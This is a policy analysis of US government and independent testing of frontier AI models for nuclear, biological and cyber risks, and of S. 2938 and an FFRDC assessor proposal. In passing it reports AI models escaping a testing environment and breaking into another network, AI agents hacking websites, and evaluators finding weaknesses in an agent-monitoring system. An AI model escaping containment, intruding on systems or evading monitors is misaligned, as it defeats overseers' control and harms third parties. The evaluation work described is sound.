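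FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts. Based on the published percentages, roughly 80 out of 300 were harmless. The classifier's only mistakes were missed weapons queries. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the weapons queries, so weapons queries must have been about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2).

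If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 80 harmless prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3/80, or 3.75%.

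| Harmless prompts, with no false alarms | True rate could still be | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. They also apply only to conversations like those in the test, which were about nuclear topics. A classifier that sometimes wrongly flags a question about uranium enrichment will hardly ever flag conversations on unrelated subjects such as cooking.

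Even so, the difference between the rows matters a great deal, because real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon are presumably very rare. Suppose a million harmless nuclear conversations come with 100 genuine attempts, of which the classifier would catch about 95. With 37,500 false alarms, only about one flag in 400 would be real, and reviewers would struggle to find it. With 100 false alarms, nearly half the flags would be real. A test with 80 harmless prompts cannot show which of these situations Anthropic is in.

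The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations, but Anthropic found that real ones were messier. It applied the classifier to a portion of Claude's traffic, and when the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic reported that the classifier still performed well but did not publish its false-alarm rate in real use.

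If the test had about 220 weapons queries, the classifier missed about 11. It later caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but a determined adversary might assume such a filter exists and disguise the questions. Anthropic gave no figures for disguised questions.

These numbers measure how well Anthropic's safeguard spots people asking about nuclear weapons. They don't measure whether Claude could help those people. The NNSA's red-teaming addressed that question, but its results are not public.

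### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could work similarly with the NNSA. On February 27, 2026, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a clash with the company over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

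There is no public information on what became of the NNSA's work with Anthropic. The order concerned the use of the company's products, and the government can test a model without relying on it, as CAISI does. But red-teamers need a working copy of the model on a government-approved system, and a ban on the company's technology could easily end that access. Any laboratory that tests models under a voluntary arrangement could lose access in the same way.

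### The Los Alamos biology study

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an uplift study with OpenAI that would cover practical work in a biology laboratory rather than answering questions about biology. OpenAI said the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work. The original plan was to use GPT-4o, whose vision and voice features would let it guide people at the bench.

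For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. This is the only one of the laboratories' known AI tests with data that outsiders can examine in detail.

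Each volunteer had to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task is harmless, but a would-be attacker might need some of the same skills. On the first day, volunteers inserted a ring of DNA carrying the proinsulin gene into the bacteria. On the second day, they grew the altered bacteria and switched the gene on. On the third day, they collected the cells so the laboratory could check for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, a machine that identifies molecules by their mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

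| | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 | 2 |

The groups were so small that the apparently large effect in the first row could easily be luck. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favor about one time in four. For the gap in the last row, the figure is one time in two. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistically significant results and described it as a pilot.

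The study had other weaknesses. Biologists offered help to volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than they would have been for people working alone. The task was also fairly easy, and if most people can do it with only the internet, there is little room for a model to raise the success rate.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had already described the study less cautiously. Its July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, states that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". In the paper, the results are only "consistent with" such an effect.

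The observations are arguably more useful than the scores because they help explain where models fail novices. In early trials, the version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Volunteers also found the video and voice distracting and mostly relied on the written instructions, so the team switched to o1. It gave better directions, but its long answers slowed people down. In both groups, most first-attempt failures came on the second day. The team suggested that developers could reduce the danger by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

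Romero-Severson and colleagues went further, arguing that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They suggested basing the group's size on how persistent the imagined attacker is. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the study should have at least 100 people using the model, so that it can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. That is a little optimistic, because an event with a 1% chance per person has only about a 63% chance of happening at least once among 100 people.

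Romero-Severson and colleagues' broader argument is not very convincing, since officials deciding what to do about a model need to know roughly how much it helps. Active Site, an outside research group, has since run a much larger trial. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how the group randomly gave novices either internet resources alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that the models did not significantly affect completion of a core set of tasks among the 153 participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues are right, though, that such trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Their own took 17 months from announcement to results. They recommended running a few large studies to find out exactly where models help people, then turning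 the findings into automated tests that evaluators can run on each new model. A national laboratory could contribute to this research without having to keep up with model releases.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI provided access to the models. Some of the laboratory's scientists wanted to do the research, and no one has announced a permanent testing program that came out of it. OpenAI's models also run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, but *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, from the Department of Energy, describes this use as a way to help the weapons laboratories with their work and does not mention evaluating the models.

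### Livermore's testbeds for the power grid

Lawrence Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office have built two systems for testing AI in the energy sector. The first, Mjölnir, was launched in April 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). It tests models that help plan and run the power grid. A utility or supplier uploads its model, and Mjölnir runs simulated attacks on it, some to make it behave wrongly and others to extract private data from it. The user learns how vulnerable the model is and can compare it with alternatives.

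This is useful to a utility choosing software, but it falls short of evaluating a frontier model. Users must upload the model, which a utility that buys access to Claude or ChatGPT cannot do because it does not have the weights. Mjölnir also mainly measures a model's vulnerability to attack, while evaluators of frontier models worry at least as much about attackers using a model to cause harm.

The second system comes closer. Livermore and the cybersecurity office released Stormbreaker in July 2026, as an extension of Mjölnir for large language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods:

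- In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the setup, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They might find, for example, that an agent can barely read a substation's controls until someone gives it the right software tool.
- In limit discovery, testers make a task harder and harder until the model fails. An agent that can diagnose one fault in a simulated grid might next face two faults at once, and then two faults and a broken sensor.

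Configuration transfer gives evaluators a systematic way to elicit a model's capabilities. Limit discovery lets testers keep raising a test's difficulty so that it doesn't become saturated. Stormbreaker can test both attacks on the grid and defense of it, so CAISI or the NSA might well want to use it.

The department has described what both systems are for, but neither announcement names a model that has been tested or reports a result. Stormbreaker is less than five months old, so that may change. Idaho National Laboratory has a separate project with industry on the safety and resilience of AI for the grid. Power systems are the only field in which the laboratories have clearly built lasting facilities for testing AI. They built them mainly for grid operators, who want to know which AI systems they can rely on.

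### What outsiders can check

Some of the secrecy around testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is unavoidable. If the NNSA announced that a particular model gave good advice on weapon design, people seeking that advice would know which model to use.

But the NNSA could, without those risks, publish how many models it tested in a year, how long each evaluation took, how many people worked on them, and whether it finished before the models' release. This information wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, and it would show whether the NNSA can do this work as fast as developers need. Biden's memorandum required annual reports to the president but no public version.

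The work that the laboratories and the NNSA have described publicly includes no named model tested before its release, which is its most important gap. Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when the NNSA began testing it in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been public for months by the time of the later tests. Los Alamos used a publicly available version of ChatGPT. The laboratories may have helped test unreleased models through the TRAINS Taskforce, since CAISI has evaluated several.

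## The case for putting the Energy Department in charge

So far, developers have chosen whether to let the Energy Department test their models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the department run the tests itself instead of lending experts to another agency. When they pressed for a vote a year later, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

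### What the bill would require

The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. This threshold measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the model is, and the leading developers' best models have probably all passed it. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

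Developers of these systems would have to take part in the department's testing program and hand over whatever it needs on request, which could include the code, training data, model weights and details of the training process. The same duties would apply to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A company that refused to hand over its weights could be fined even if it had released nothing.

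However, the bill sets no test that a model must pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains none. A company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The department might be able to delay a release by deciding that "participate" means waiting for the tests to finish, since the bill neither defines the word nor limits how long testing may take.

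The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of human control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the system's operators, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. The department would use classified tests, red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent outside assessors.

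Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year after that. The plan would recommend standards and licensing requirements, and could propose a new agency. The program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

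Blumenthal said the bill would give the public information about AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. But the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress, and much of the testing would be classified. It also doesn't require developers to report incidents after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, said that testing before release is important but not enough, and urged lawmakers to add incident reporting.

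The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns superintelligence could threaten everyone, published a favorable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI praised the bill because it would give the government information about what companies have built, but noted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally. The bill is slightly ambiguous on this point because its definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to begin a training run. But it would not require that company to tell the Energy Department about the run, and its ban on deployment covers only access outside the company.

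A ban on deployment leaves a serious gap because it does not stop models from causing harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organization's network, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 has not become law. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site, still listed that referral as the latest action in mid-2026. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but that AI industry opposition could still stop it. Blackburn also included the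 same program in a much larger discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites and systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, whose text is linked in Solender's story about the request. The timing was poor because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess, and President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a separate bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

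There is no sign that the committee has voted on S. 2938, which will expire with this Congress unless it passes by early January.

### The 2024 proposals

The idea of giving the department this job predates S. 2938. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which proposed licenses for frontier models. They listed the Energy Department as one of four possible regulators, along with Commerce, a new agency and an interagency body.

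Senator Joe Manchin, then chairman of the Senate energy committee, followed in July with the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The bill was mainly a plan to build AI for the department's own scientific and security work, with at least eight AI centers at national laboratories and 500 new researchers. But it also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The department would have studied whether AI could help produce nuclear weapons information or malware, deceive its operators, or act autonomously against human intentions. A slimmer version, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, appeared in September.

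| | Department of Energy AI Act, July 2024 | Slimmer version, September 2024 | S. 2938, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | None |
| Testing of AI risks | A program to evaluate and reduce them | A list of risks, but no separate evaluation program | Classified testing of models above the threshold |
| Duty on developers to take part | None | None | Yes, with fines |
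| Outcome | Expired | Expired | Not passed as of December 2026 |

Both 2024 bills expired when that Congress ended. They would have funded the department without giving it any power over developers. S. 2938 would grant that power but includes no money.

### Why supporters want the department

Supporters' most distinctive argument is that most of the weapons experts cleared for Restricted Data already work for the department or its laboratories. Poneman (2024) argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the department's ways of protecting such information go back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and are part of its contractors' culture. If the department were in charge, officials who received an alarming nuclear result could also learn the reasons for it, which officials at Commerce might not be able to do. But this argument covers little beyond nuclear weapons,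 since the NSA knows more about hacking and a nuclear clearance doesn't help anyone judge a question about biological viruses.

The department also has long experience with dangerous technology that private companies develop. Poneman pointed to Idaho National Laboratory, which helps several companies design new reactors while protecting each one's intellectual property. AI developers would want the same protection. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the laboratory, licenses those reactors, because Congress decided in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The Idaho example is therefore better evidence that the department can help AI developers than that it should regulate them.

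The department's security record is also mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that opposes the testing program, listed several breaches in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for US nuclear weapons. A breach of a business network doesn't show that spies could reach a classified one. But a copy of a model's weights would be valuable enough to attract serious attempts to steal it, and the department would have copies from several competing companies.

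Another argument for the department is its size. Its 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, and in 2024 they had three of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of those employees, however, were hired for work other than testing language models. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, told senators that the laboratories also work for other agencies, including on biodefense, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). This helps answer the worry that the laboratories know only about nuclear weapons, but it also weakens the case for changing who is in charge, because Commerce can use them too.

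Finally, supporters value the laboratories' stability. CAISI lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026, while some laboratories have had the same contractor for decades. A team at Los Alamos could keep its skills through years when few people in Washington were interested in AI. But a laboratory can far outlast any one assignment. The NNSA's public instruction to test models for nuclear risk lasted less than 20 months, and the program in S. 2938 would expire after seven years.

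Even if all of these points are right, supporters still have to explain why the department should lead the whole evaluation and not just the part that needs its specialists. Their best answer is that the department could hire more machine-learning engineers far more easily than Commerce could hire nuclear weapons designers. That is a good reason to put the department in charge of nuclear evaluations, but a much weaker reason to have it test for risks of cyberattacks or damage to the labor market, where other agencies know at least as much.

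Some people at the laboratories also had doubts. Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, was asking Congress in 2023 to fund a major AI research program at the department. He told senators in a briefing that the department "is probably not the right organization to be the lead on ...", according to Physics Today's *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*. His doubt carries some weight because he wanted the department to have a bigger role in AI. He was speaking about regulation, though, and might have been happier with a program that only ran tests.

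### Could the department be ready in 90 days?

S. 2938 would give the energy secretary 90 days to establish the program. Legally, that might require little more than naming a director and telling developers where to send their files. To evaluate an unreleased model properly, the department would also need cleared staff, secure computers and working tests. The bill does not mention the laboratories, so the department would first have to choose a group of them or set up its own team.

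The tests may be the hardest part, because the program has to cover every kind of incident in the bill. The bill's definition of losing control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically count. Evaluators would have to decide which failures matter. They would also have to predict a model's effect on the labor market before anyone has used it, which no laboratory test can do well.

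Earlier timetables suggest that 90 days is far too short. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the NNSA twice as long to complete its first evaluations, which covered only nuclear and radiological risks, even though the agency was already red-teaming Claude. CAISI and Scale AI took 20 months to produce their chemistry benchmark.

A lack of money would make this harder. The Foundation for American Innovation criticized Blackburn's draft for setting a 90-day deadline with no additional funding, and S. 2938 does the same. The secretary would have to take staff and computing time from existing programs, whose managers would presumably object.

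The department might be able to meet the deadline if it started with existing staff and tests. Laboratory staff with clearances could continue the NNSA's nuclear tests, while CAISI shared its tests for other risks and ran them on the developers' own servers. The department could then add its own tests over the following year. But the secretary is supposed to base the plan for permanent oversight on the program's results, and that plan is due 270 days after the program's deadline, so such a slow start would leave few results to use.

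The bill also has a drafting problem. Its ban on deployment has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. For up to 90 days, developers would have to participate in a program that did not exist yet. Read literally, this would stop them from releasing any covered model, and it might even apply to models already on sale, because the definition of "deploy" includes providing access. A court would probably interpret the ban more sensibly, but Congress could easily avoid the problem by delaying the ban until the program is ready.

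### Why the later bills chose Commerce

The three main bills of late 2026 would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department. In September, senators were discussing a separate proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The sponsors seem to have said little publicly about why they preferred Commerce to Energy, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

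Among statements by members of Congress, the 2024 framework comes closest to comparing Energy with Commerce. Its four senators credited Energy with expertise in powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience with secret information. For Commerce, they mentioned only that it could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. They nevertheless put the bill's review office in Commerce when they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned the framework into legislation, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

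One likely reason is that CAISI is already there. The Foundation for American Innovation called it "a far more natural home for model evaluations" because it has relationships with both the developers and the laboratories. But the think tank also liked that testing at CAISI is voluntary and did not want the government to demand model weights. Its argument therefore supports keeping CAISI as it is and only partly supports the late-2026 bills, which would let the government block dangerous models.

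Commerce has also shown it can act against a developer. On June 12, 2026, it made Anthropic suspend access to a model, using what Senator Schiff's office called "an infrequently used authority." Schiff criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc and unpredictable, and his MONITOR Act would replace it with a regular approval process. Writing rules for a department that already uses such a power is simpler than creating the power elsewhere.

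Congress could choose Commerce and still use the Energy Department's experts. Under the 2024 framework, whichever body Congress chose would employ its own AI engineers and could borrow nuclear, biological, chemical and cybersecurity specialists from other agencies. Blackburn's draft would permanently authorize CAISI and create the Energy Department program, so the two could work side by side. She would still have to decide which one a developer should go to first.

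## The case for MITRE, RAND and similar centers as outside assessors

The Defense Department already sponsors federally funded research and development centers with secure computers and cybersecurity staff who hold security clearances, so it could have them test AI models without a new law. Mingyan Liu proposed this in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 9, 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. The centers would work under Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme for identifying models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA director would still decide which models qualify.

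### One agency as author and judge

Liu objects that the NSA director helps write the classified benchmark and set the threshold, then decides which models meet it. Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark and threshold, but the order only requires the director to consult others on individual models. No outsider is in a position to notice if the NSA wrongly labels a model as dangerous, which delays the developer needlessly, or misses a dangerous one, which is then released without safeguards.

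The secrecy also gives developers less reason to volunteer, because they cannot see what the NSA is testing or whether it treats competitors the same way. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and even who may read it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. RAND is not on the list. The plan, which also appears with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, has five steps:

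1. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments write the benchmark, as they do under the order.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department issues a task order to a suitable center, and the developer gives that center access directly.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full logs. It might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them.
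4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report. For each standard, the verdict is "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
5. The NSA director reads the report and makes the decision.

The memo describes the centers as assessors of "evaluation standards", but in these steps they only apply a benchmark that other people wrote. That would catch a badly run test, but if the benchmark's threshold is too high, a center that applies it perfectly will miss the same dangerous model the NSA would have missed. The Defense Department could fix this by having one center review the benchmark before another uses it.

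Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early, a step that doesn't depend on FFRDCs. Without published criteria, Liu argues, officials could favor companies they already know. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, set up in 2021, never published clear membership rules, and its first members were mostly large cloud and security vendors such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. CISA's own advisers later told it to explain how companies could join. NIST's criteria would cover a company's role in critical infrastructure, its security, whether the public benefit matches the commercial advantage, and whether it will log how it uses the model. Liu puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year.

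### How far the FedRAMP comparison goes

The proposal is modeled on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which agencies rely on when they buy cloud computing. An accredited outside assessor examines a company's service and writes a report on how well it meets federal security standards. Only an official at the agency can then decide whether to accept the risk, and the official can use the report instead of doing the technical work.

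This is a sensible way to separate evidence from decisions. Liu's version improves on FedRAMP in one respect, because the Defense Department would assign and pay the FFRDC, whereas a cloud company normally hires its own FedRAMP assessor. But the comparison is weaker in other ways.

FedRAMP's standards are public, so a cloud company can check its own service first and dispute a finding it thinks is wrong. An AI developer would get a second opinion based on a test it can't see. Tech Policy Press has published a simpler remedy modeled on export controls, where exporters can look up limits such as processor speed. Officials could keep the detailed benchmark secret but publish a rough screen based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. This would cost very little, but it wouldn't catch testing errors, which Liu's assessors are meant to do.

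The plan would also do little to inform the public. Tech Policy Press pointed out in another article that drug approvals involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. Under the order, almost everything happens inside an intelligence agency. A classified report from Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon would give the NSA director better evidence, but outsiders still couldn't read it.

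Another difference is the assessor's relationship with the agency that decides. The Defense Department sponsors all four centers, and the NSA is part of it. The NSA also directly sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center, which makes that center an odd choice for checking the NSA's work. Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on having no assessor. That seems right for the other three.

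Finally, testing a model's abilities is harder than checking security controls. An assessor can establish fairly conclusively whether a cloud service encrypts its data, but a low score on a hacking benchmark may only reflect poor prompting. Two competent centers could honestly reach different verdicts on the same model, so their skill at testing models matters a great deal.

### What the centers have published

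Liu's main evidence is the Software Engineering Institute's work on the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The institute helped design the certification and its assessment standards, and helped train more than 160,000 people in the defense contracting workforce. This is a good record of turning loose promises into auditable requirements, but it is little evidence that the institute can find out what a new language model can do.

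MITRE has more direct experience. In February 2025, Kouremetis and colleagues published *OCCULT*, a framework for testing whether language models can help with realistic cyberattacks. One test is a multiple-choice exam on attackers' methods, and in another the model acts as an attacker inside a simulated computer network. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was the first to answer more than 90% of the exam questions correctly. In the simulation, newer versions of Llama and Mixtral did markedly better than older ones.

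DeepSeek-R1 had been out for only about a month, so MITRE can evidently test a model quickly. But anyone could download these models, so MITRE didn't need a developer's cooperation or a secure way to receive secret weights. The exam is also out of date. If a model from early 2025 could score over 90%, the exam can't distinguish between the best models of late 2026. It is unclear whether one of MITRE's FFRDCs did the work.

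RAND's best-known tests concern biology. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey asked three models to guide a user through recovering poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that all three could do so accurately. They concluded that other evaluators had underestimated the danger. However, nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory, and when Active Site tested novices in one, AI gave them no significant help. An earlier RAND red-team exercise, published in January 2024, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

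The 2025 study came from RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which is not one of its four FFRDCs. RAND could therefore choose the question and publish an alarming answer without a government sponsor, but the study is not evidence that RAND's Army or Air Force center could run a classified evaluation.

The other candidates are harder to judge. The Software Engineering Institute, which is entirely an FFRDC, wrote guidance with OpenAI in 2024 on evaluating language models for cybersecurity. They recommended realistic tasks over exams of factual knowledge, which is good advice, but the guidance is not itself an evaluation of a model. Much of the work at Lincoln Laboratory and most of it at the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center is classified, and neither is known for a public evaluation of a frontier model, though they may well have done excellent work in secret. Liu points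 to the four centers' classified projects on cybersecurity and machine learning, such as detecting and patching software flaws, and those skills overlap with what the benchmark needs.

### Fitting an assessor into 30 days

In May, President Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order with a 90-day review, but withdrew it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ninety days would have given an outside assessor ample time. The 30-day limit is tight, and the administration seems unlikely to extend it after withdrawing the longer version.

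Liu's plan also has a problem with the order of events. Under the executive order, the 30 days start only after the NSA director has decided that a model is covered. Liu wants the center's results to inform that decision, but also wants the center to take over the 30-day assessment. It can do both in the same month only if the NSA makes a provisional decision at the start, perhaps using the developer's own test results. If so, a workable schedule might be:

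| Days | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set up the model and repeat a few of the developer's tests to confirm that it runs properly | Engineers from the center and the developer |
| 3–5 | Run the full benchmark with standard settings and compare the scores with earlier models' | The center's engineers |
| 6–16 | Improve the prompts and tools to draw out the model's full ability, and try to defeat its safeguards | Engineers and hacking specialists |
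| 17–20 | Check a sample of the grading by hand and repeat any surprising results | The same team |
| 21–22 | Ask the developer's cleared staff about suspected faults in the setup | The center and the developer |
| 23–25 | Write the classified report | The center |
| 26–30 | Consult other agencies and decide | The NSA director |

The 11 days of elicitation that start on day 6 matter most and are the easiest to lose. In step 2 of Liu's plan, the Defense Department issues a new task order for each model. If the paperwork took two weeks after the developer offered access, the center would finish the standard run on day 19 and have to start writing its report four days later. It would have no time for elicitation unless it skipped the checks, and it might report that a dangerous model was harmless.

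Most of the paperwork therefore has to happen before any model arrives. The Defense Department could sign one broad task order with each center and add models to it by sending a brief notice. Each developer would need a confidentiality agreement with the center and a few employees with clearances. The center would need a copy of the benchmark, scores from earlier models, and isolated computers on which the developer has already installed an older model as a rehearsal. Officials should also decide how to treat a model judged "undetermined", because hurried testers will probably use that verdict often and the memo has no rule for what follows. Treating such a model as covered would be the cautious choice.

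Liu estimates that the centers would need 20 to 30 staff-years annually for 15 to 30 evaluations. That is roughly one staff-year each, or a dozen people working for a month, which seems reasonable for the schedule above. At 30 evaluations a year, an average of two or three would be under way at once, and more when rival companies released models at the same time. Computing infrastructure and report writing would bring the total to between 38 and 58 staff-years, less than 1% of what Congress lets the Defense Department buy from its centers.

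The plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Liu calls these figures starting points for a proper estimate, and suggests a smaller one-year pilot if the money isn't available. One of Liu's reasons for not leaving the work to CAISI is that its budget is only $10 million. But the plan's running costs alone would be two to five times that, so Congress could solve the problem by giving CAISI the same money. Liu's other, better reason is that the work involves classified material, and the centers already have cleared staff and secure facilities. But much of the first-year money is for facilities and hiring, so the existing staff and facilities are evidently not enough.

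The Government Accountability Office has criticized FFRDCs for problems such as weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and expanding missions. Liu replies that these are failures of governance and cost that don't much affect the centers' technical ability. That's a fair answer about ability, but the main purpose of an outside assessor here is to make the NSA's decisions more credible, and poor oversight would undermine that credibility.

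### The private alternative

Developers already let private evaluators test their models. The best known are METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether models deceive people. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to METR's *Updates*. The national laboratories have published nothing comparable.

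METR also works quickly with very few people. In 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Earlier that year, a single METR employee did much the same at Anthropic, also in three weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, says there are few rigorous and secure outside assessors, and that their study designs differ so much that results are hard to compare. It also considers outside assessment particularly useful in classified fields where developers lack the data or expertise, which is an argument for FFRDCs.

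METR's most ambitious project so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

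The public part of the analysis uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

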